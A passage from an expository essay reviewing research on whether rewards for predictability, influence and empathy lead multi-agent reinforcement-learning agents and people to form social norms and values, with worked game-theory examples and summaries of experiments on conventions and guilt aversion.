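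Agents rewarded for alignment with their team did less well in larger mixed teams. In teams of six agents with different sizes and speeds, they scored 639 points, while agents given the better curiosity reward scored 703. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents find it harder to predict teammates unlike themselves, so the alignment reward misleads them. Performance also fell when the researchers added noise to the agents' predictions.

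These experiments are only a limited test of whether predictability leads to good norms, because the task reward already specified what a good outcome was. The tasks also required little exploration. Ma and colleagues warn that in richer settings, such as language and gesture, expectation alignment might create social dynamics that hinder a group.

### Agents rewarded for influence

An earlier line of work rewarded agents for changing what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent ask how another would have behaved if it had acted differently:

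influence of A on B = D( P(B's action | A's action) ‖ P(B's action) )

Suppose Bob goes left half the time overall, but 90% of the time when Amelia goes left. Her influence when she goes left is then 0.53 bits. If Bob always went left whatever she did, she would have no influence, even though he would be perfectly predictable. Averaged over many situations, the reward equals the mutual information between their actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. The reward is therefore higher for agents who respond to each other than for agents with fixed habits.

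Groups of five agents played two games about gathering apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot gather apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many. The table compares three versions of the influence reward with a standard learning algorithm and an earlier method that penalized agents when rewards were unequal.

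| Agents | Cleanup, total reward | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 89 | 485 |
| Dislike of inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from the agent's own model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than the standard algorithm in both games, but none beat the older method in both. In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple and stand still otherwise, so the others could tell from its movements that an apple was outside their field of view. It gained influence by making its behaviour informative, as the mutual account would predict, but it was rewarded for having an effect.

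An agent can influence another without helping it. In a further test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and standard agents never did. Releasing the trapped agent was the obvious way to affect its behaviour, but in a different environment the most influential act might be to lock the box. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way.

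Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are safer. In their design, a listener learns only from the task reward and can ignore a message, so it should respond only to messages that help it. The most influenced agents did tend to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the agents met repeatedly, so a liar would lose its influence over time. Jaques and colleagues say this may not hold when agents meet only once.

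Their work also shows why a group's total reward is a poor measure of whether its norms are good. They trained other agents to value everyone's reward directly, and these groups earned high totals in Cleanup, but in every solution with a total above 20, at least one agent earned zero or negative reward. In Harvest, a group could earn a high total because one agent had failed to learn to pick apples, which left more for the rest. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs from their main results. When they weighted total reward by how equally agents shared it, the agents with the influence reward still did better.

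### Wanting to be understood

More recent studies examine more closely whom such a reward benefits. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an agent seeks control over future states and treats other agents as structured interference. The agent can behave selfishly or altruistically depending on whose control it maximises, and the idea of control does not determine that choice.

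Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tested whether a wish to understand others is enough to bring agents together. Two agents move around a circle, and both feel a buzz when they meet. Only one feels a buzz when it crosses a fixed object or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a constant distance. In similar earlier experiments, people spent most of their time interacting with each other.

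The researchers first rewarded the agents only for curiosity. Each agent predicted whether it would feel a buzz at the next step and received the most reward when a confident prediction turned out wrong. Over five runs, these agents showed no overall preference for each other, because objects could also keep surprising them. The researchers then rewarded agents either for imitating and being imitated or for influencing and being influenced. In both cases, the agents came to prefer each other's company. With the influence reward, they still did when the researchers delayed their reactions so that they had to anticipate each other.

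This is some of the clearest evidence that a wish to understand others and a wish to be understood by them can lead to different behaviour. But the researchers built both wishes into the agents, and each agent learned to deal only with its partner, so the simulation doesn't show where a wish to be understood would come from or whether it would spread through a population.

In the last experiment, only the first agent had a task. It earned points when the second agent was in one half of the circle and lost points when it was in the other, and the rewarded half changed from episode to episode. The second agent earned no points for its position. With the rewards for mutual influence, the first agent learned to steer the second to the rewarded half by giving or withholding interaction. Without these rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. Steering also worked less well when the second agent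 was rewarded for influencing others but not for being influenced.

Fernando and colleagues present this as a way to get cooperation from a partner who has nothing to gain from the task. The second agent had no other interests, so steering it did no harm. If it had needed something in the other half of the circle, the same drive to be influenced would have made it easy to exploit.

### Predicting a partner and caring about one

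The Prisoner's Dilemma is a stricter test, because an agent that predicts well still gains by defecting. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* uses the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and separates predicting a partner from caring what happens to them. An agent scores each action by:

G = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × partner's score

The scores are expected payoffs with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The weight λ is 0 for an agent that cares only about itself and 1 for one that cares only about its partner. Some agents also learn about their partner as they play, including how cooperative it is and whether it returns favours. These agents get an extra reward for information about how much the partner cares about them.

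The researchers ran each pairing 25 times for 100 rounds:

| Both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Care only about themselves, do not learn about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| Care only about themselves, learn about the partner | 0% | 96% |
| Give the partner's welfare a weight of 0.6, learn about the partner | 95% | 0% |

Modelling the other agent achieved nothing on its own. In a related run, pairs with little concern for each other soon acted alike in almost every round, but they did so by both defecting. Synchrony between two agents is therefore poor evidence that their arrangement is a good one.

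The payoffs explain why concern made such a difference. If an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is:

5λ − 1 − p

When λ is above 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is no longer stable. The cost k could never have this effect, because it made every existing expectation harder to break.

Under the same formula, an agent with weaker concern (λ = 0.3) prefers to cooperate if it is sure its partner will defect, and to defect if it is sure its partner will cooperate. By cooperating with a defector, the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 4. By cooperating with a cooperator, the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3. Bicchieri's norm follower does the opposite, so concern of this kind is a poor model of a norm of reciprocity.

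It also leaves agents open to exploitation. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it cooperated while its partner defected, and earned about 5 points less per round. Against an agent that always defected, it forecast its partner's moves almost perfectly and still cooperated. Better prediction could not protect it because nothing in the formula would make it withdraw. The researchers suggest letting an agent's concern depend on how much the partner seems to care in return, but they have not built this.

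Prediction raised cooperation in some circumstances. When both agents had a weight of 0.4, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53%. Planning ahead helped much more against a partner that copied the agent's last move. An agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds if it considered only the next move, and in 95% if it looked two moves ahead, because it could then foresee that cooperating now would bring cooperation later. Against a partner with the same weight that did not reliably return favours, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

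### Closed groups

If people want to reduce uncertainty, they can find a simple story about the world attractive even when it is false. In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) argue that "us versus them" stories appeal partly for this reason. Such a story can become part of how its believers predict events, so they no longer treat it as one possibility among several.

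Suppose a town has lost jobs, and a resident thinks four causes are equally likely. Her uncertainty is 2 bits. If she becomes 97% confident that newcomers are to blame and gives each of the other causes 1%, her uncertainty falls to 0.24 bits. Clear evidence that one of the other causes was responsible would then have a surprisal of 6.64 bits. This belief makes her feel certain, but it lowers her prediction error only if she doesn't come across that evidence or explains it away.

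A closed group makes this easier. Its members hear the same story from one another, and Kastel and colleagues' agents formed such groups just by visiting those who agreed with them. A member who starts to doubt the story would also incur the penalty k for surprising her friends if she said so. The group may be very good at predicting what its members will say but poor at predicting anything else. It may even agree on something its members would not have chosen alone, as the collective bias in some populations of language models showed.

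Albarracin and colleagues add that people who already benefit from a dominant story have a reason to spread it, because it keeps attention on them. This can lead to echo chambers and conspiracy theories. Their argument is theoretical, however, and people may join closed groups for friendship, status or protection as well as for certainty.

### Manipulation and hierarchy

Someone who can change what people expect of you can also change what you do. In Theriault and colleagues' model, this is how Amelia gets the salt without offering Bob anything for it. But suppose a manager tells a new employee that her colleagues expect her to work on Saturdays. If a free Saturday is worth 1.5 points to her and she would lose 2 by surprising her colleagues, she will come in, even if the manager made it up. After a few weeks of this, her colleagues really will expect it.

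This manipulation differs from the false signals that deceived Schumann and colleagues' simulated drivers. The employee's belief about her colleagues is false at first, but her compliance makes it true, so she may never discover the deception. She would be safer if she asked her colleagues directly or cared less about surprising them.

People also differ in how much they lose by surprising others, and this difference can turn an equal relationship into an exploitative one without any threat. Suppose Amelia and Bob start out cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Amelia loses 2 points if she surprises Bob, but he loses nothing if he surprises her. He defects, which gives him 5 points instead of 3. Amelia now gets 0, but defecting would give her 1 − 2 = −1, so she continues to cooperate. Both soon expect the arrangement to last.

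Albarracin and colleagues describe a similar process on a larger scale. Powerful people get others to carry out their plans, which gives the powerful more time and information for making new ones. They can then pursue more options at less risk and attract still more followers. Those at the bottom may follow a script that reduces uncertainty mainly for those at the top. People with power have less to fear from surprising others, so their k in the example is probably smaller.

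The argument does not show that hierarchy comes from a wish to be predictable. Landowners and employers also control what people need to live, and someone who would lose her home by disobeying has reason to obey even if she doesn't mind surprises. The wish to be predictable might explain why some people still defer when they have little to lose by disobeying.

### Exploration, novelty and shared goals

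Defenders of the mutual account can reply that people also want to learn, and so have a reason to test conventions as well as follow them. Theriault and colleagues' idea of constructing allows for this. Yuan and colleagues describe the trade-off in repeated games, where players who explore too much lose efficiency and those who stop too early may miss a better strategy. Albarracin and colleagues point to fiction, which lets people try out other ways of living without the risks.

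A taste for novelty can be added to the earlier games. Suppose doing something unexpected brings Amelia v points of interest. In the Stag Hunt, she then switches from hares to the stag if p is at least:

(3 + k − v)/4

If v is as large as k, the threshold returns to 75%, as if she cared about neither predictability nor novelty. In matching pennies, if Bob had k = 2 and v = 1, he would get 0 instead of −1 by switching to tails, so he would stop letting Amelia win. But valuing novelty also weakens good arrangements. Two people who cooperate because k is 2 would start to defect if they also gained a point from doing something new.

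Novelty therefore makes change easier without directing it towards anything better. Nomura and Horii's agents were drawn to unusual artefacts but could not tell whether an unusual pot was useful. It may help to reward each agent for the novelty of what its teammates observe as well as for its own discoveries, as *MIR* (2025) does. Such an agent has a reason to open a door for a teammate, but still no reason to prefer a good discovery to a bad one.

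Agents can behave differently and still be predictable. *R3DM* (2025) gives agents roles and rewards them when their roles help predict their future behaviour, while encouraging different roles to behave differently. In its example, drones spread themselves across two fires. But unequal roles, such as a servant's, can make behaviour just as predictable.

Shared goals are a better answer, because they favour some changes over others. Suppose the hunters weigh each other's welfare by λ, as in the empathy study. Amelia now switches from hares to the stag if p is at least:

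(3(1 − λ) + k)/4

With k = 0.5 and no concern for Bob, she needs to be 87.5% confident that he will hunt the stag. If she cares about his payoff as much as her own (λ = 0.5), she needs only 50%. The threshold falls because if she hunted hares while he hunted the stag, he would get nothing, and she now counts that as a loss. She still needs some trust in him, because hunting the stag alone would help neither of them.

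However, people can share goals within their group but not with outsiders. A village may divide its stag fairly while keeping its neighbours away from the hunting ground, and the villagers may expect one another to do both.

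## Do shared expectations become values?

Suppose one of these villagers moves away and hunts with a stranger who doesn't know the village custom and expects nothing from her. If she still gives the stranger half the stag, even though she will go hungrier, she values fair sharing for its own sake, whereas if she keeps it all, she was only following a norm at home. Supporters of the predictive view can argue that people who meet the same expectation often enough come to want what it requires. Critics can reply that people follow a standard only while others expect them to, however long they have practised it.

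### How an expectation could become a preference

In *Imagination vs. routines*, Bortolotti, Conti and colleagues (2024) argue that traditions, laws and customs give people shared predictions and so reduce uncertainty in social life. Someone who complies signals commitment to the community, and others can predict what she will do without knowing what she thinks.

This explains why norms are useful, but a value also requires a change in what people want. In active inference that change looks easy, because an agent could learn its prior preferences the same way it learns other probabilities, by counting what usually happens.

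Suppose an agent counts fair and unfair meals, starting with one of each. After 98 fair meals, the count is 99 to 1, so its prior preference gives a fair meal a probability of 0.99. The agent now prefers a fair meal to an unfair one by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. If taking all the food is worth 3 bits to it, it will share, even with a stranger who expects nothing. Each fair meal also adds to the count, so the agent's own behaviour strengthens the preference.

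The agent can also lose its preference for fairness through the same counting. Suppose it moves to a town where people grab whatever they can. After 12 unfair meals the count is 99 to 13, and the preference is worth only 2.9 bits, so the agent starts grabbing too. Bicchieri asked whether a truthful person would stay truthful among liars. This agent would stay fair for a dozen meals, so its preference is more like a habit that changes slowly than a value.

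An agent that stopped counting at some age would pass Bicchieri's test. But it would also keep every other custom it had grown up with, including the unfair ones, and its designer or evolution would have to set that age. The same problem arises with the animal that must not get used to the dark room.

Theriault and colleagues don't claim that their model explains values. They use "moral obligation" for when an internalised personal value moves someone to act, even against others' expectations. Suppose everyone at dinner expects Amelia to laugh at a cruel joke. Her sense of should pushes her to laugh, because silence would surprise people. If she stays silent because she thinks cruelty is wrong, she is acting on a moral obligation, which their model leaves out. The distinction depends on the motive, since a person might share food because of a value, a sense of should or a wish for praise.

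A value is easiest to recognise when it conflicts with what others expect, and then the sense of should, the felt pressure to meet others' expectations, works against it. Deriving values from mutual prediction therefore requires a mechanism that the model doesn't contain.

### From "people expect it" to "one ought to do it"

Facts about what people predict also do not imply what anyone ought to do without a further premise about what people ought to do. Margaret Gilbert imagined a community in which everyone takes tea at four, and everyone knows this. When Sally invites Charles to tea at five, he is a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it, so even a firm shared expectation need not create an obligation.

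Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, and Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* sets out the premise behind this argument. Other things being equal, Lewis says, we presume that people ought to do what others prefer, especially if the others can reasonably expect it. The "ought" comes from this premise, which already expresses a value, namely concern for what other people want. Guala describes the resulting obligation as external to the convention, because it comes from prudence and from separate norms against harming people.

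The best reply is that a theory of how people come to feel obliged doesn't have to justify the obligation, just as psychologists can explain how children come to believe that seven is prime without proving it. People who have long expected some behaviour may come to feel that it ought to happen, even if the inference is a bad one. This makes the claim empirical, but the theory must also explain why some expected behaviour, such as keeping promises, feels obligatory while other expected behaviour, such as taking tea at four, does not.

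Two other theories add something to expectation to try to explain the difference. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that people make a norm by expressing support for it to one another, often without words, much as legislators make a law by voting. On this view, teatime isn't a norm because nobody has expressed support for making it one. Tomasello (2019), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, traces obligation to a "we" that people form together, which holds each member to shared expectations. If either theory is right, people don't feel obliged just because they can predict one another.

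### Paying to keep a convention

Guala and Mittone tested whether people will keep to a convention when it no longer pays. Students in Exeter and Trento played in anonymous groups of three. Each player chose red or blue, and each earned 10 tokens if all three choices matched. Most groups soon settled on a colour and kept to it.

In the tenth and last round, one player in each group learned privately that the payoffs had changed. If she kept to the group's colour, all three would get 200 tokens, worth about €6. If she switched, she would get 300 and the others nothing. Her partners did not know about the temptation, but she knew they would find out afterwards what she had done.

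Only 29% of the tempted players switched. In a one-shot version, where the group had no history, the tempted player saw the other two choose a colour and then faced the same decision, and 68% switched. The stakes for the partners were the same in both versions, so concern for their earnings can't by itself explain the difference. *How history and convention create norms* (Guala and Mittone, 2010) concludes that conventions tend to turn into norms, an idea it traces back to David Hume.

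Guala thinks it unlikely that the players were just following a habit, because other experiments show that even small changes in payoffs can disrupt coordination. In a later experiment with four tempting rounds, people also conformed about as often in the last of these rounds as in the first. To check for reciprocity, the researchers had a computer make the partners' choices, so that the tempted player had no deliberate act to repay, but this made no difference.

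The experiment is good evidence that a shared history makes people more willing to pay to conform. But after nine rounds the partners also had firmer expectations, and the tempted player knew that deviating would disappoint them and that they would learn why. She may have conformed to avoid letting them down or looking bad. Guala leaves open whether the extra pressure comes from a joint commitment, as Gilbert believes.

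Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues (2022), in *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, measured people's normative beliefs more directly. As conventions formed in the laboratory, the researchers asked participants what people ought to do, what they thought others believed about this, and what they approved of. Even in that short time, the conventions gained normative force and became harder to change. The effect was strongest when a convention led to equal outcomes and incentives then changed only slightly. Predictability alone would make an unequal convention just as resistant to change, so participants probably came to the experiment with a concern for equality that made equal conventions easier to endorse.

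### When nobody will find out

In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) tried to separate the wish to meet expectations from the wish to look good. They had 318 students in Italy play a trust game in pairs. The first player could end the game at once, with €5 for each player. If she trusted the second player instead, he could keep €14 and leave her nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave her a five-in-six chance of €12 and otherwise nothing.

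In one version, the second player could send the first player a message before she decided, and she would find out afterwards whether he had rolled. In two others, he could also secretly take €13 and leave her with nothing, and she would believe that he had rolled and been unlucky. Someone who cared only about his image would prefer this to rolling, because he would look honest and earn €3 more.

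| What the second player could do | Rolled the die | Took the secret exit | Openly kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | 54% | – | 46% |
| Send a message, use the exit | 33% | 20% | 48% |
| Use the exit, no message | 18% | 23% | 60% |

A third of the players who could send a message still rolled when they could have cheated in secret. Andrighetto and colleagues infer that those who took the exit would have rolled if the other player could have found them out. This is plausible, but 70% of messages in the group without the exit contained a promise, compared with 43% in the group with it. The players wrote these messages before they heard about the exit, so the difference was presumably due to chance. Players who had promised to roll were more likely to do so, which may explain part of the gap in rolling between the two groups.

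The researchers also asked the second players what they thought others expected. When the exit was available, rolling was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought the first players considered a roll (−0.11). It correlated more strongly with how many first players they thought felt entitled to a roll (0.29) and how many other second players they thought felt obliged to roll (0.33). Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people are motivated by expectations that seem legitimate, not by mere predictions.

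That conclusion counts against the sense-of-should model, in which Bob's prediction creates the pressure regardless of what he thinks is right. But the evidence is weak, because only 13 people in this group rolled and only the last of the three correlations was statistically significant. The paper also reports no test of whether the correlations differ. The players stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices.

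A player's own belief that he ought to roll was about as closely related to rolling (0.29) as his beliefs about others were. He might have rolled because he valued keeping his word, or because he thought others had a right to expect it. Separating these motives would require players who believe that they ought to roll but that nobody else thinks so.

Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of an observant Jew who would feel guilty about eating pork in private. Nobody would suffer or even be surprised, so it is hard to explain his guilt by other people's reactions. The guilt could still depend on what he thinks his community believes he ought to do. We would learn more about his values by asking whether he would eat pork if the community dropped the rule.

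### The dispute over guilt

Economists who study guilt aversion have argued over whether people try to meet expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg introduced the die game in 2006, in a version without the exit in which the first player never learned what the second had done. They found that players who rolled thought the first players expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts. When Andrighetto and colleagues repeated this version with the two sets of players in separate rooms, they found a weaker correlation of 0.22, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the original players, who sat in one room, may have doubted that their choices would stay secret.

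Even a strong correlation between people's generosity and what they believe others expect would be hard to interpret. A generous person may assume that everyone is like her, and so believe that others expect generosity. In that case, her generosity causes her belief. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, call this a false consensus effect. To rule it out, they asked recipients what they expected and passed the answers on to the people deciding how generous to be. In three experiments, the correlation between these expectations and generosity was close to zero. They concluded that guilt aversion is smaller than researchers had thought.

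*A Note on Testing Guilt Aversion* questions whether their method is neutral. It compares three approaches: asking people what they think their partner expects, telling them what the partner expects, and letting them choose an action for each possible expectation. The first and third gave similar results. When the researchers told people that their partner expected no kindness, they were 43 to 65 percentage points more likely to make a kind choice than with the other methods. This would weaken the correlation between expectations and kindness, so the near-zero result may come partly from the method.

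These people were kind after learning that their partner did not expect it, which is what we would see if they valued kindness. But a partner's low expectations might also arouse pity or a desire to prove the partner wrong. And a recipient who predicts selfishness may still think that the other person ought to share.

Guilt aversion would not show that values exist, even if the original result held up. A person who is generous only to avoid disappointing others should stop being generous once she is sure they expect nothing.

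### Commitment to a partner

*Intrinsically motivated norm compliance and the sense of obligation* (Michael and Tummolini, 2025) examines why people comply with norms without an outside incentive. This theoretical review combines the theory of basic psychological needs with work on learning programs that generate some of their own reward. Complying can be rewarding without anyone's praise if it satisfies a need, such as the need for close relationships.

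In *I Know I Should* (Leibo, Levine and colleagues), the outline of a 2025 symposium, Michael, Tummolini and others describe how working together might create this motive. Partners have to adapt to what they expect of each other, which makes their expectations visible. For example, when Amelia and Bob carry the sofa downstairs, Bob may shift his grip because he expects her to hold on. She can see that he is relying on her, so she holds on even though her arms hurt. The speakers say a range of experiments supports the idea that joint action produces a sense of commitment. They believe this sense of commitment makes people persist even when their interests differ, and that it can provide a basis for social norms.

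This explains how Amelia can feel bound by an expectation without first wondering whether it is legitimate. But her motive depends on Bob, and her commitment to hold the sofa ends once they have put it down. To form a value, she would have to generalise from many such cases to something like "don't let people down", and then care about that even with strangers who were not relying on her.

In the same outline, Theriault and colleagues describe a newer model of how people influence each other. To direct a partner's behaviour, an agent first has to let the partner influence it. It temporarily gives up its own goals and settles into a predictable pattern with the partner, which lets it learn how the partner responds. Because the agent gives up its goals only temporarily, the model doesn't explain how it would acquire new ones.

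### Equality and freedom

Hoey (2021), in *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, makes a more ambitious attempt to connect uncertainty with values. He argues that individuals prefer to predict one another with simple models, which are easier to learn, but that a group benefits when its members' models have a high capacity, meaning that they can cope with many kinds of people. The group can then absorb newcomers and try out more ideas.

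Hoey compares the problem to two boys looking for each other in the dark with adjustable torches. If both use narrow beams, they will probably miss each other. If both use wide beams, they meet easily, but the light is faint. They do best with two medium beams, or with one wide and one narrow.

In the simplest version of the model, a single number, σ, stands for capacity, and the group's free energy is:

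F = 1/σ² + 2σ + (2/3)σ³

The first term is the group's difficulty in fitting the individual, which falls as the individual becomes more flexible. The other two terms together are the individual's difficulty in fitting the group, which rises with the individual's flexibility.

| Capacity (σ) | Group's difficulty | Individual's difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.08 | 5.08 |
| 0.84 | 1.42 | 2.07 | 3.49 |
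| 2 | 0.25 | 9.33 | 9.58 |

The total is lowest at about 0.84, which Hoey calls the "sweet spot". If the group's term counts 100 times as much, the lowest point moves to about 2.4, so larger groups need more flexible members.

Hoey identifies high capacity with freedom and low capacity with equality. In a diverse society, people have to expect many kinds of behaviour, so an unusual act hardly stands out and everyone is freer to choose. People in a uniform society can predict one another and feel secure, but they have less freedom and find change harder to handle.

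He extends this to three kinds of uncertainty and matches each with a kind of freedom. Uncertainty about what people do corresponds to positive freedom, or the opportunities a group offers. Uncertainty about the emotional meaning of actions corresponds to negative freedom, or a person's ability to choose among her options. Uncertainty about how the two fit together corresponds to republican freedom, or not being subject to anyone's unaccountable will. On this account, a society can give up some of one freedom for more of another and keep the same overall balance.

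Only the trade-off in the formula comes from a derivation, and that derivation depends on strong assumptions. Hoey treats the rest of the group as one agent, assumes that nobody is still learning, ignores outside forces and sets the individual's distance from the group's average at 1. Putting his stated values into the previous line of the derivation seems to give 8/(3σ²) for the first term instead of 1/σ². The sweet spot would still exist, but at about 1.07.

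Hoey acknowledges that the steps from the formula to values are conjectures. He proposes that a society's diversity becomes capacity in each member's mind, that freedom is an estimate of this capacity and equality its inverse, and that the trade-off appears in people's beliefs about freedom and equality.

Equating equality with similarity is the weakest of these steps. Citizens with equal rights can live very different lives, and a tyrant can make his subjects dress and behave alike. Hoey's claim that perfect freedom and perfect equality cannot exist together follows largely from defining one as the inverse of the other. Another problem is that capacity describes what an agent can predict, not what it wants. A group could be at the sweet spot without any member caring about freedom or objecting when somebody lost it.

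### Taking the partners away

Researchers could test directly whether artificial agents acquire values from one another. They would train agents together, then run each one alone, without the reward for being predictable, to see whether it keeps the group's habits. For example, the agents might gather berries and earn extra reward for doing what the others expect. One group might settle on walking clockwise around each bush before picking, and another on anticlockwise. Either habit wastes time, so an agent on its own has a reason to drop it.

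The agents should spend some of their training alone and continue to learn throughout the test. If they had never been alone during training, their behaviour when alone might only show that they had not recognised the new situation. If they stopped learning once their partners were removed, they would continue to circle bushes because nothing in them could change.

Some of the persistence would also come only from slow learning. Suppose an agent estimates that circling a bush is worth 3 points and going straight to the berries is worth 1. Once its partners have gone, circling earns nothing, and each attempt lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value. The agent will circle 11 more bushes before its estimate falls below 1. To control for this, the researchers could train other agents alone, with an ordinary reward for circling, and then withdraw the reward. If the agents trained in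 groups kept circling no longer than those trained alone, they would have shown only a habit.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't acquire a value in the strict sense, because its designer fixes what it gets rewarded for. Its goals don't change, even if its estimates are out of date. An agent that learns its prior preferences could pass the test, but it might pass too easily, because it could strengthen a preference just by acting on it, like the agent that counted fair meals. The researchers should therefore also prevent it from circling for a while, then see whether it resumes once it can.

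Friston and Frith's songbirds come fairly close to this test, since they stopped singing when they could not hear each other. But the researchers gave the birds their songs at the start instead of letting them develop the songs together, and singing brought no reward that could be taken away.

Guala and Mittone's last round comes closest to testing this in people, but the partners were still there and still expected the group's colour. A stricter test would move the tempted player to a new group that had never played, tell her that its members expected nothing, and charge her €3 to choose her old colour. Probably few people would pay. More might pay to keep up a custom of equal shares, but many of them would have cared about fairness before the experiment. The researchers would therefore need to measure how much participants cared about equal shares before the first round and after the last.
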